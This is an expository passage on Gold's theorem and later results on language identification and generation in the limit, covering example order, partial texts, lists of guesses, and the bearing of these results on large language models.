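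The difference comes from whether blocks can be empty, as the sequence of descriptions (a)+(b)+, (a)+(b)+(a)+(b)+ and so on shows. If + means "one or more", the first description covers strings with one block of a's followed by one block of b's, the second covers strings with two such pairs of blocks, and so on, so no string belongs to two of these languages. If + means "zero or more", any block can be empty, so each language contains the one before it. The union of this infinite chain is the set of all strings of a's and b's. The permitted description ((a)+(b)+)+ covers that set, so the class contains both the chain and its union, and Gold's proof applies.

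### Are all interesting classes unlearnable?

Recent papers often describe Gold's and Angluin's results in sweeping terms. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold showed that identification is impossible for "essentially any interesting collection of languages". *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes Angluin's work as ruling out identification for "the vast majority of language families".

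These claims are true of every level of Gold's hierarchy above the finite languages, but they are too strong for classes in general. The pattern languages and Angluin's restricted regular languages are infinite classes with varied structure, and both are learnable from positive examples. It is also unclear what a "majority" of classes would be, because infinitely many classes are learnable and infinitely many are not.

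Other authors are more careful. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Generation in the Limit* that few natural families satisfy Angluin's condition, with the pattern languages a notable exception. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) make an exception for "highly constrained families of languages", which they describe as much more restricted than the regular languages. That description fits the multiples and the finite languages, but the pattern languages are not a subclass of the regular languages. Some pattern languages, such as the one generated by xx, are not regular, and some regular languages are not generated by any pattern.

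Shinohara's *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful* gives a stronger counterexample. It studies languages described by elementary formal systems, a kind of logic program with finitely many axioms. A restricted version of these systems can describe every context-sensitive language. Shinohara showed that, for any fixed limit on the number of axioms, the languages described by these restricted systems are learnable from positive examples. So every context-sensitive language belongs to a learnable class that contains infinitely many others.

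Without a limit on the number of axioms, the class would contain all the context-sensitive languages and would be unlearnable. With the limit, it can still include L∞, which needs only two axioms, one for the string a and one that adds an a to any run of a's. Gold's theorem implies that only finitely many of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on can be described within any fixed limit, since otherwise the class would contain an infinite ascending chain and its union. The limit makes the class learnable because it excludes all but finitely many of these languages.

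### Complexity within a language and relations between languages

In all these examples, learnability depends on how the candidate languages are nested, and the complexity of any one candidate does not determine it. The languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞ are among the simplest there are, yet the class containing all of them is unlearnable. A class that contains only one language is learnable because the learner can always guess that language, even if it is so complex that no grammar describes it.

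Johnson argues that several writers on language have missed this distinction. In 1997 the anthropologist Terrence Deacon wrote that Gold had proved that nobody could discover rules as complex as those of a natural language without explicit error correction. Deacon attributed the difficulty partly to the layered structure of sentences, which hides the rules from the learner. Johnson replies that the difficulty lies in how the possible languages are related, and that Gold's proof places no restriction on their internal structure. Elman and colleagues make the same mistake in their remark about relative clauses.

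A class of languages must be infinite to be unlearnable from positive examples, but some infinite classes are learnable, including the multiples and the pattern languages. The philosopher Jesse Prinz wrote in 2002 that there are too many possible grammars for a learner to choose among them without information about which are wrong. Johnson's counterexample is an infinite class of languages, no two of which share a string, so the first example identifies the target.

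Complexity can still matter indirectly. A learner that must be prepared for every language up to some level of Gold's hierarchy has more candidates to consider as that level rises, and from the regular languages upwards these include an ascending chain and its union. The added candidates cause the difficulty. A complex grammar or set of human values is no harder to identify than a simple one if the competing candidates are nested in the same way.

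Charikar and colleagues show that richer examples can remove the difficulty without changing the languages. In their model each string comes with a sequence of colours, one for each point in the string, much as comments accompany source code. They prove that k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable class of languages over a k-symbol alphabet learnable. They choose the colours so that whenever one candidate language is contained in a larger one, at least one string of the smaller language is coloured differently in the two. If the target is the smaller language, the learner eventually sees this string with the smaller language's colours and can reject the larger one.

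## The assumption that examples may arrive in any order

Charikar and colleagues made classes learnable by adding information to each example. Lange and colleagues note that Gold's model assumes nothing about the order of the examples or how often each one appears. Ruling out some sequences of examples may also make an unlearnable class learnable.

### What the proof needs from the teacher

In the proof of Gold's theorem, the teacher shows the string of six a's only after the learner has guessed L₅, however long that takes. This step relies on the assumption that examples may arrive in any order, which lets the teacher time each new string according to that particular learner's guesses.

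The proof fails if we limit how long the teacher can wait before showing a new string. Take the class that contains L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞. Suppose the teacher never shows more than 1,000 strings in a row that it has already shown while some string of the target is still missing. The learner can then guess L∞ until it has seen 1,001 repeats in a row, and after that guess the set of strings seen so far. This strategy identifies every language in the class.

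The learner does not need to know the limit. It can keep track of the longest run of old strings that was followed by a new string. When the current run of old strings is longer than this record, it guesses the set of strings seen so far. Otherwise it guesses L∞. If the target is finite, new strings eventually stop appearing, so the current run grows past the record and the guess stays correct. If the target is L∞ and some limit exists, the record can be exceeded only finitely many times, so the learner settles on L∞. The teacher can defeat this learner only with delays that grow without limit.

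The proof works even if the teacher never repeats a string. In the class described earlier, K₁ contains every run of b's and the string a, K₂ contains every run of b's and the strings a and aa, and so on. The class also includes the union of all these languages. The teacher can show a new run of b's at every step and hold back aa until the learner guesses K₁, then hold back aaa until it guesses K₂. A promise to keep supplying new strings therefore does not help the learner, because the teacher can still delay the strings that distinguish each language from the next.

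Parents do not time their sentences to mislead a child about grammar, and Johnson argues that the texts on which learners fail do not occur in any normal environment. Our conclusions about more ordinary texts depend on exactly how we restrict them.

### Texts that a simple program prints

The one exception among Gold's results for text concerns text printed by a primitive recursive program, which fixes the length of its loops in advance. If the learner may answer with a generator, a single learner can identify every recursively enumerable language from such text. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, calls such text "anomalous" and points out that it makes more languages learnable than any of Gold's informants do, even though it contains no negative examples.

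The learner can use identification by enumeration, but with a list of programs that print texts. At each step it guesses the first program on the list whose output so far matches the text exactly, with the same strings in the same order. Suppose the list begins with these four programs:

| Program | Output |
|---|---|
| P₁ | a, a, a, a, a, a, … |
| P₂ | a, aa, a, aa, a, aa, … |
| P₃ | a, aa, aaa, aaaa, … |
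| P₄ | a, aa, a, aaa, a, aaaa, … |

If the text begins a, aa, a, aaa, the learner guesses P₁ after the first string, P₂ after the second and third, and P₄ after the fourth. If the text continues this way, the learner never changes its guess again. P₄ prints every run of a's and nothing else, so it generates L∞ and the guess is correct.

The same reasoning works for any text of this kind. Some program on the list prints the text, and only finitely many programs come before it. Each of those either prints the same text or differs from it at some step, and then the learner discards it. The learner therefore settles on a program that prints the whole text and so generates the target.

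The restriction to simple loops matters because the learner has to compare the text with every program in turn. A computer can list all the primitive recursive programs, and each of them always produces its next string. A list of all programs would include some that run forever without printing anything more, and the learner could not distinguish them from slow ones. The restriction excludes many orders of presentation, but the only recursively enumerable language it excludes is the empty one. Every other such language has a text of this kind, printed by a program that runs the language's generator a little at a time and repeats an earlier string whenever the generator has produced nothing new.

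The learner must be allowed to answer with generators because it may know the program that prints the text without knowing which strings the program will print. For example, a program might print a longer run of a's each time some other computation produces a result, and repeat old strings in the meantime. Its language is L∞ if the computation produces infinitely many results, and otherwise one of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. No algorithm can determine, for every computation, whether it produces infinitely many results, even if the algorithm may change its answer finitely many times. A learner that has to supply a tester must determine this, so Gold's theorem still holds for testers.

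A teacher that is a primitive recursive program can still react to the learner's guesses. But the teacher's own program is on the learner's list, so the learner eventually settles on it or on another program with the same output. Either one correctly generates the language the teacher shows.

Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result, perhaps because of how the learner succeeds. It settles on a program that generates the teacher's sequence of strings, and can then predict every later string. A child who learned this way could predict, word for word, everything its parents were going to say. But what people say next depends on what happens around them, and there is no reason to expect that such a program could generate it.

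### Texts in which every string recurs

It seems more realistic to assume that a string in the target appears more than once. *Variants of iterative learning* argues that in daily life people repeat information if it is important. In a recurrent text, also called a fat text, every string of the target appears infinitely often.

Recurrent texts don't change which classes a learner that remembers everything can identify. Suppose learner A identifies a class from recurrent texts, and learner B receives an ordinary text t₁, t₂, t₃, …. B can show A t₁, then t₁ and t₂, then t₁, t₂ and t₃, and so on, and copy A's latest guess. A receives a recurrent text for the target language and settles on the right language, so B does too.

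Recurrent texts do help learners with little memory. Consider a learner that remembers only its last guess, and a class that contains these languages:

- the set of all runs of b's
- for each n, the set of all runs of b's together with the run of n a's
- for each n, the set of all runs of b's except the run of n b's, together with the run of n a's

A learner with full memory can identify this class. It guesses the set of all runs of b's until a run of a's appears, say aaa, and then checks whether it has seen bbb. A learner that remembers only its last guess can't do this. If it can identify the set of all runs of b's, there is a locking sequence of examples from that set, after which no run of b's changes its guess. If bbb is not in that sequence, the teacher can follow the sequence with bbb or leave bbb out, and then show aaa and all the other runs of b's. The learner has the same guess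 in both cases when aaa arrives, so it makes the same guesses from then on, although the two targets differ.

In a recurrent text, bbb must appear again after aaa if bbb belongs to the target. When aaa arrives, the learner can guess the language without bbb and correct itself if bbb turns up later. It doesn't have to remember the earlier strings, because its guess already records that it should watch for bbb. In general, if a class is identifiable from ordinary texts, some learner that remembers only its last guess and a fixed number of recent strings can identify it from recurrent texts.

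Recurring strings can also make a task harder. In language generation in the limit, the learner must eventually produce only new strings of the target language, but it does not have to identify the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies generators with no memory, which respond to each string with an infinite set of strings. If the response to one string b of the target is wrong, the teacher can show x₁, b, x₂, b, x₃, b and so on, and the generator repeats the mistake forever. But if each string appears only finitely many times, every countable class of infinite languages has a memoryless generator that succeeds, because it responds wrongly to only finitely many strings of any target.

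The teacher's control over order also limits how much a short memory helps. Kleinberg and colleagues studied a generator that remembers the last W strings and asked how much of the target language it could be guaranteed to cover for any class of a given finite size. However large W was, the guarantee was no better than with no memory, because the teacher can put long stretches of uninformative strings between the informative ones. A generator that chose which strings to keep had a better guarantee.

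### Random examples

Randomly drawn examples do not depend on the learner's guesses. Suppose the draws are independent and the learner knows how often each candidate language produces each string. If L∞ produces the run of n a's with probability 1/2ⁿ, the chance that 100 draws contain no run longer than three is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million. The absence of longer runs is then strong evidence for a smaller language. Horning builds on this idea for context-free grammars. His data depend "in some known fashion" on the true grammar, because each grammar comes with probabilities that determine how likely it is to produce each string, and the learner uses Bayes' theorem to compare grammars. He proves that grammars are identifiable from text, but his condition on the text and his standard of success differ from Gold's.

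The difficulty returns if the learner does not know the probabilities, because the teacher can make strings very rare, which has the same effect as the long delays in Gold's proof. Suppose the teacher may give the strings of the target any positive probabilities, and the learner must succeed with probability one whatever they are. The teacher starts with L₁, so every draw is a, and at some step t₁ the learner guesses L₁. The teacher now gives aa a probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in the first t₁ draws. The learner will probably still guess L₁ at step t₁, but the target is now L₂, so there is a later step t₂ at which it will probably guess L₂. The teacher then gives aaa an even smaller probability, and so on. In the end every run of a's has a positive probability, so the target is L∞. But at each of the steps t₁, t₂, t₃, … the learner probably guesses a finite language, and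 with a probability well above zero it does so infinitely often.

Horning's result is therefore compatible with recent work showing that some impossibility results still hold under random sampling. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting a language model's false statements after seeing only true ones is exactly as hard as identification from text. It adds that its results extend to randomly generated data by techniques like those of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, who studied sampling from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. Partial knowledge of the distribution can be enough, since the learner in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) needs only a way to compute a lower bound on the probability of a given string in a given language. If a string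 has a probability of at least 1/100 in some language, 1,000 random draws from that language have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing it. Anyone who says that random examples get around Gold's theorem therefore has to say what the learner knows about the probabilities.

### Texts that leave part of the target out

Gold's teacher can delay a string for any finite time but must show it eventually. Without this guarantee, even one missing string can make a learnable class unlearnable. Suppose the class consists of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, plus an infinite language that contains every run of a's and the string b. This class is learnable from complete texts, because b appears only if the target is the infinite language. If the teacher may leave b out, the learner must recognise the infinite language from runs of a's alone, and Gold's proof applies again.

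*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) lets the teacher leave out much more. The teacher chooses a target and any infinite part of it, and shows only the strings in that part, in any order. The class of sets that contain every positive whole number except one is learnable from complete texts. But if the teacher shows only even numbers, the missing number could be any odd number, and the learner cannot find out which.

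Generation is still possible, since Kleinberg and Wei prove that one algorithm can generate in the limit from incomplete texts for every countable class of infinite languages. In a simple version of their method, the generator first crosses out every candidate that lacks a string shown so far. It then takes the remaining candidates in list order and intersects as many as it can while the intersection stays infinite, using at most t of them at step t. Finally, it outputs a new string from the intersection.

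Suppose the target is every number except 7 and the teacher shows only even numbers. At step t, the generator skips the first t numbers it has not seen and outputs the next unseen one.

| Step | Number shown | Numbers avoided | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 7 (wrong) |
| 4 | 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 11 |

From step 4 on, the generator always avoids 7, although it never identifies 7 as the missing number. The method works in general because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. Any of them that lacks a string the teacher will show is eventually ruled out. The others and the target contain everything the teacher shows, so their intersection is infinite. After finitely many steps, the target is always one of the languages being intersected, so every output belongs to the target.

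Kleinberg and Wei also define a weaker form of identification for incomplete texts. The learner may guess the intersection of finitely many candidates, and from some point on its guess must contain everything the teacher will ever show and nothing outside the target. They give an exact topological condition for when this is possible, which extends Angluin's condition. The class of sets that lack one number fails even this weaker standard. The teacher begins with even numbers. Since the target could be the set that lacks 3, the learner must at some point leave 3 out of its guess, and the teacher then shows 3. The teacher does the same with 5, 7 and every later odd number, and shows all the even numbers along the way. The text then contains every number except 1, so the target is the set that lacks 1, and the learner has wrongly left out a number infinitely often.

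An incomplete text reduces how much of the target a generation algorithm can be guaranteed to cover. Kleinberg and Wei measure coverage as the long-run share of the target's strings that the algorithm generates, counted along a fixed list. With a complete text, the best guarantee is one half, because the teacher can show about half of the strings before the algorithm generates them. If the teacher shows only a share α of the target, the best guarantee is α/2.

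## The assumption that the learner must find exactly the right language

Kleinberg and Wei's generators eventually produce only correct strings, but they would fail Gold's criterion because they don't have to identify the target language. That criterion requires the learner to settle permanently on exactly the right language, but it sets no deadline.

### Time limits

Johnson's argument applies to any two languages that share a string, not only {a, b} and {a, c}. A teacher can make the learner miss the deadline by presenting only shared strings until it has passed. So under a deadline, the only learnable classes are those in which no two languages share a string.

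The teacher in this argument may show one string over and over. If we count only different strings, a fixed number of examples is enough in some cases. For instance, if two infinite languages have exactly ten strings in common, eleven different examples always identify the target. But *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a pair of languages for which no number is enough. One language contains every string over the alphabet, and the other contains every string of even length. The teacher can show a million different strings of even length, and both languages will still fit. Without a deadline, the pair is easy to learn, because the learner can guess the even-length language until a string of odd length appears.

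Johnson cites a 1989 estimate by Morgan that a child acquires a language after hearing about 4,280,000 sentences. Because children learn in a limited time, he distinguishes Gold's criterion from what psychologists usually mean by learning. They mean that almost any normal child in almost any normal environment comes to speak the target language, or one sufficiently similar to it, between the ages of one and five. Unlike Gold's criterion, this standard sets a time limit, but it also accepts a language that is only similar to the target. Gold's learner already has unlimited time, so if it has to succeed on every text, only accepting a similar language can help it.

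### Guesses that are almost right

Gold requires the learner to settle on a single description. A slightly looser standard lets it switch forever between different descriptions of the right language, such as the two grammars for even runs of a's. A class that contains an ascending chain of languages and their union is still unlearnable under this standard. In the proof of Gold's theorem, the target is L∞ and the learner guesses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, so it guesses the wrong language infinitely many times.

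*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* uses this looser standard and, for a learner with a single guess, arrives at exactly Angluin's condition. The looser standard therefore makes no additional classes learnable if the learner can be any function, but Lange and colleagues reported that it does if the learner must be a computer program.

A second way to loosen the standard is to accept guesses that are wrong about only finitely many strings. Gold's standard already allows finitely many wrong guesses, but this one allows every guess to be wrong in this limited way. Some classes that are unlearnable under Gold's standard then become trivial to learn. One example is the class of all sets of positive whole numbers that leave out only finitely many numbers, including the full set. A learner that always guesses the full set is wrong about only finitely many numbers, whatever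 the target is.

But the chain L₁, L₂, L₃, … with its union L∞ remains unlearnable. The learner must end up guessing finite languages if the target is some Lₙ, and infinite languages if it is L∞. The teacher can follow the same stages as before, except that each stage ends as soon as the learner guesses any finite language. If some stage never ends, the target is finite but the learner keeps guessing infinite languages, each wrong about infinitely many strings. If every stage ends, the target is L∞ but the learner guesses a finite language infinitely often.

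This argument works for any infinite ascending chain of languages. Each language in the chain lacks infinitely many strings of the union, because every later language adds at least one. So a guess that differs from a language in the chain by only finitely many strings differs from the union by infinitely many.

### A short list of guesses

A learner could also give a list of k guesses at every step, and succeed if, from some step on, the list always contains the target. Two guesses are enough for the chain L₁, L₂, L₃, … together with its union L∞: the learner always guesses L∞ and the set of strings seen so far. The same strategy works for the class of all finite languages together with one infinite language, with that infinite language as the first guess, so Gold's theorem does not hold for learners with two guesses.

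*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* shows that a list of k guesses is enough if and only if the class can be divided into k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. It is simple to show that such a division is sufficient, because k learners can work side by side and pool their guesses. The proof that it is necessary uses a version of tell-tales with k levels. For example, the class that contains all finite sets of positive whole numbers, along with the set of multiples of each positive whole number, cannot be learned with one guess but can be learned with two.

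Some classes need longer lists. Consider the sets of positive whole numbers that leave out at most two numbers. Three guesses are enough, one for each possible number of omissions. With only two guesses, a teacher can defeat the learner as follows:

1. The teacher shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the full set is on the learner's list.
2. The teacher leaves out a number that has not yet appeared, say 50, and shows the others until the set without 50 is on the list. If the full set is no longer on the list by then, the teacher shows 50 and returns to step 1.
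3. If both sets are on the list, the teacher leaves out a second number, say 70, until the set without 50 and 70 is on the list.

The list holds only two sets, so it now lacks either the full set or the set without 50. The teacher goes back to presenting the missing set, starting with the smallest number in that set that the text has omitted so far. If the teacher returns to the full set infinitely often, every number eventually appears, and the full set is missing from the list infinitely often. Otherwise, the teacher eventually leaves one number out permanently, and the set without that number is missing from the list infinitely often. If some step never ends, the learner fails on the set the teacher is presenting at that step.

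In general, the class of sets that leave out at most k numbers needs a list of k + 1 guesses, and no list of fixed length is enough for the class of all sets that leave out finitely many numbers. A learner allowed finitely many mistakes could learn that last class trivially, but it could not learn the chain with its union, which needs only two guesses here. The two ways of loosening the standard therefore help with different classes. If we write each number n as a run of n a's, every set that leaves out finitely many numbers is a regular language, so no list of fixed length is enough for the regular languages.

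Drawing the examples at random does not reduce the number of guesses the learner needs. The paper proves that if k guesses are not enough when the examples may come in any order, they are also not enough when the examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. In that case, for some target language and some distribution, the probability that none of the k guesses is the target does not fall to zero.

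A list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. The paper points out that in ordinary statistical classification, a learner can test its k hypotheses on further data and keep the best one, so a list adds nothing. A learner can't run that test on a text. For example, if the target is L₃, every string the learner will ever see fits both L₃ and L∞.

### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that, at each step, the learner outputs a string instead of guessing a language. It succeeds if, from some step on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. A learner with this task is called a generator here, though Gold used that word for programs that served as grammars. The teacher may still show the strings in any order and never comments on the outputs. The candidate languages must all be infinite, since a generator would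 run out of new strings if the target were finite.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can generate in the limit for every countable class of infinite languages. These classes include the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages, neither of which a learner can identify from positive examples.

Generating new strings from a language can be easier than identifying the language. For example, suppose each language Kₙ contains every run of b's and the runs of up to n a's. No learner can identify the class made up of K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on, together with their union, but a generator can succeed by always outputting a run of b's that has not appeared.

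Runs of b's are safe because they belong to every candidate that fits the data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a hidden convex shape, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Someone who sees a few of its points cannot tell what the shape is, but can safely name new points that lie between them.

Often no unseen string is certain to be in the target. Suppose each candidate consists of an arithmetic progression (such as 5, 10, 15, …) and finitely many other numbers, and the text so far is 3, 10, 14. Every other number is missing from some candidate that fits this text. For example, 15 is not in the candidate that consists of 3, 10, 14 and all numbers from 16 up. The generator has to guess, and in this class it can add the difference between the two largest numbers so far to the larger one. If the target consists of the multiples of 5 together with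 3 and 14, and the two largest numbers so far are 20 and 30, the output is 40. The target has only finitely many extra numbers, so eventually the two largest numbers shown both come from the progression, and every output after that is correct.

### How the algorithm chooses a string

The general method works with a list of the candidates, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. If the generator simply used the first candidate that fits the data, it would have the same problem as identification by enumeration, because no example can rule out an early candidate that is too large. A smaller candidate is safer. If one candidate lies inside another, every string of the smaller one belongs to both. The safest choice would be a candidate that fits and has no other fitting candidate inside it, but some infinite classes have none. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each candidate only with those before it:

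A candidate is critical at step t if it contains every string seen so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains those strings.

At step t, the generator picks the last critical candidate among C₁ to Cₜ. It then goes through all strings in a fixed order and outputs the first one that belongs to this candidate and has not yet appeared in the text.

Suppose the target is C₄₀. If any of the 39 earlier candidates lacks a string of the target, that string eventually appears in the text and rules the candidate out. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate that still fits contains the whole target, so C₄₀ is critical and stays critical. From then on, as long as the generator has reached step 40, the last critical candidate is either C₄₀ or a later one, which must lie inside C₄₀ because C₄₀ is an earlier candidate that fits. Either way, the output belongs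 to the target.

The following table applies the method to three candidates. C₁ contains all positive whole numbers, C₂ the even numbers and C₃ the multiples of 4. The target is C₂, and the text begins 4, 8, 12, 16, 6.

| Step | Number shown | Candidates examined | Last critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | C₁ | C₁ | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | C₁, C₂ | C₂ | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | C₁, C₂, C₃ | C₃ | 16 |
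| 4 | 16 | C₁, C₂, C₃ | C₃ | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | C₁, C₂, C₃ | C₂ | 2 |

The generator is wrong at step 1 because it examines only C₁. With a list this short, it could examine all three candidates from the start, output 8, 12 and 16 at the first three steps, and never be wrong. But its outputs would be too narrow, because it would produce only multiples of 4 until the teacher showed a number such as 6, and the teacher can delay that for as long as they like.

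With an infinite list, the outputs may stay narrow forever, because each time a new example rules out a narrow candidate, the generator may find another one further down the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that it may end up using thinner and thinner parts of the target. They compare the early wrong outputs to hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements, and the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should.

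To find the critical candidates, the generator has to know whether one infinite language is contained in another, but it cannot establish this by testing strings one at a time. The final version of the algorithm avoids this problem by comparing the candidates only on the first m strings in the fixed order. It raises m until it finds a new string in the candidate that is currently the last critical one. Raising m can disqualify a critical candidate but never add one, so the last critical candidate changes at most t − 1 times at step t and the search ends. The algorithm therefore only needs to test whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

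### How many examples a generator needs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any class with finitely many languages, a fixed number of different examples is always enough for generation. In their example of a class with two languages, all strings and all strings of even length, no fixed number is always enough for identification. Generation needs no examples in this case, because strings of even length belong to both languages.

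In general, m + 1 different examples are enough, where m is the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many strings in common. The candidates that still fit after that many examples have more than m strings in common, so they must have infinitely many in common, and the generator can output these. For example, suppose one language contains the numbers 1 to 10 and all larger odd numbers, and another contains 1 to 10 and all larger even numbers. After the teacher has shown 1 to 10, any new number the generator outputs could be wrong, but the eleventh different number shows which language is the target.

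For an infinite class, there may be no single number of examples that is enough for every target. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that every countable class has a generator for which the number of different examples needed depends on the target but not on the order of the text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does not have this property, because a teacher can delay its success for any length of time. Like the generator already described for incomplete texts, the new one intersects candidates as long as the intersection stays infinite.

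This generator must be able to determine whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee if it can only test whether individual strings belong to a language, even for classes of two languages. Their proof constructs the two languages while the algorithm runs. The teacher shows only strings that belong to both languages, and any other string that the algorithm tests or outputs goes into just one of them. Each new string the algorithm outputs is therefore wrong for one of the two languages, however many examples the teacher has shown.

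Even when some number of examples is enough for generation, it may be impossible to compute that number. Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute such a number for every pair of context-free grammars that generate infinite languages. Their proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. From any program, they construct two grammars. If the program stops after t steps, the two languages have exactly 2ᵗ strings in common. Each shared string is a complete record of the program's run, with one of two separator marks after each step. Neither grammar can check the whole record, so one checks the odd-numbered steps and the other checks the even-numbered steps.

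Suppose an algorithm could return a sufficient number m for these two grammars. We could then choose t so that 2ᵗ is at least m. If the program stopped after t or more steps, the languages would share at least m strings, but only finitely many. The teacher could show all the shared strings without revealing the target, so m examples would not be enough. The program must therefore stop before step t or run forever, and we could find out which by running it for t steps.

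For regular languages, the number of examples needed is computable but enormous. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one letter at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Arenas and colleagues show that if there are n languages over two letters, each described by an automaton with at most s states, then 2 to the power sⁿ examples are enough. For four languages and ten states, this is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits. They also construct classes of languages for which the number needed grows doubly exponentially.

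Much simpler languages can also need very many examples. Suppose the alphabet has 20 symbols, numbered 1 to 20. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol occurs at most once in a string and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second language swaps these two rules. A string belongs to both languages only if it contains every symbol exactly once, and there are about 2.4 quintillion such strings. A teacher could show all of them, and a generator still couldn't be sure that any new string was in the right language.

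Arenas and colleagues also prove an exponential lower bound for the pattern languages, a class that a learner can identify in the limit. These numbers are all for the worst case, in which the teacher begins with the strings the candidate languages share. The generator would learn much more from a single string that the candidates don't all share.

### Covering the whole target

The generator that produces only runs of b's never produces a run of a's, even if the target contains all of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator can avoid such gaps. Charikar and Pabbaraju make this question precise by supposing that the text could stop at any step, so at each step the generator must specify the endless sequence of strings it would output if the text stopped there.

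Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas studied generators that must, from some step on, plan to output every string in the target language and no others. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that a generator can do this only if every language in the class has a tell-tale. If the learner can be any function, computable or not, tell-tales are also enough for it to identify the target, and it can then plan to output exactly the target's strings. So, computability aside, a generator can meet this requirement for the same classes that a learner can identify.

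Charikar and Pabbaraju also define a weaker requirement, exhaustive generation. From some step on, the planned sequence may contain only finitely many wrong strings, and together with the examples and the earlier outputs, it must include every string of the target. A generator can meet this requirement for some unidentifiable classes. One such class consists of the set of all integers and every set made by removing one integer from it. The generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, and at most one of these numbers is wrong.

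Exhaustive generation is still impossible for any ascending chain together with its union. At any step there are only finitely many examples and earlier outputs, so a planned sequence that meets the requirement differs from the target in only finitely many strings. By guessing the set of strings in that sequence, a learner could identify the target with only finitely many errors, which we have seen no learner can do for a chain with its union. Charikar and Pabbaraju use such a chain in their own impossibility proof. Its languages are the sets of all integers from −n up, and its union is the set of all integers.

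Arenas and colleagues report, citing Kalavasis and co-authors, that covering the whole target is also impossible in general when the examples are random. But a generator can still be guaranteed to cover part of the target, up to one half, the fraction that Kleinberg and Wei established for complete texts.

A generator that answers prompts must also be able to produce strings from more than one safe part of the target language. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of this task, the teacher also supplies the beginning of a string at each step, and the generator must complete it into a new string in the target. They prove that one algorithm succeeds in the limit for every countable class of infinite languages, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of each prompt.

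But when the generator must complete prompts, there can be no number of examples, fixed in advance, that is always enough, even with only two possible languages. Suppose both languages contain all strings that begin with a. The first also contains the odd-length strings that begin with b, and the second also contains the even-length ones. The teacher can show any number of strings that begin with a and then give b as the prompt, and the generator can't know whether the completed string should have odd or even length.

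### Language models as evidence

Arenas and colleagues contrast the negative results of Gold and Angluin with the success of large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large collection of text and then produce text. These models learn from finite samples that consist mainly of positive examples. Arenas and colleagues take the models' success to suggest that a learner can generalise usefully without identifying a grammar.

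This success is compatible with Gold's theorem, which is about whether one learner can succeed on every language in a class and on every text. A language model is trained on one finite collection of text, in an order that nobody chose to mislead it. The trained model corresponds at most to one guess at one step, so it cannot show whether the training method would settle on the right answer for every other language in the class. People also judge a model by whether its sentences are acceptable, without requiring it to match English exactly, and that is much closer to generation than to identification.

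Language models have learned from examples alone to write grammatical sentences, which Gold's theorem is commonly but wrongly said to rule out. The class of regular languages cannot be identified in the limit from positive examples, but generation in the limit is possible for the class of all infinite regular languages.

It is less clear that the theory of generation explains why the models succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that model builders use the statistical regularities of text, and should. But they argue that generation does not fundamentally depend on these regularities, since it is possible in the limit even when a teacher presents the examples in the worst order. However, Arenas and colleagues show that success against such a teacher can require more examples than anyone could collect. Language models learn from an amount of text that people can collect, so they presumably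 benefit from conditions that the worst case excludes, perhaps regularities in the text or built-in limits on what the model can learn.

Fluent output also doesn't show that a model has identified the language. In the example with three candidates, someone checking a generator's outputs against the even numbers would find no mistakes even if it produced only multiples of 4. Prompts are a harder test because the person writing them chooses which part of the language the model must produce, but even perfect answers would not show that the model has identified the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an algorithm for the infinite context-free languages, a class no learner can identify from text. From some point on, it correctly completes every prompt the teacher gives, as long as some new string of the target begins with that prompt. The algorithm never has to label a string as outside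 the language.

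## The assumption that no negative examples are given

With an informant, a program can identify every class in Gold's hierarchy up to the primitive recursive languages, but from arbitrary text it can identify only the class of finite languages. The difference is that an informant also provides strings outside the target language, labeled as such.

When examples are labeled, identification by enumeration works, because the learner can guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the target is L₃ and the list is L∞, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, from the proof of Gold's theorem.

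| String and label | Candidates newly ruled out | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| a (in) | None | L∞ |
| aaaaaa (out) | L∞, L₆ and everything after L₆ | L₁ |
| aa (in) | L₁ | L₂ |
| aaaa (out) | L₄ and L₅ | L₂ |
| aaa (in) | L₂ | L₃ |

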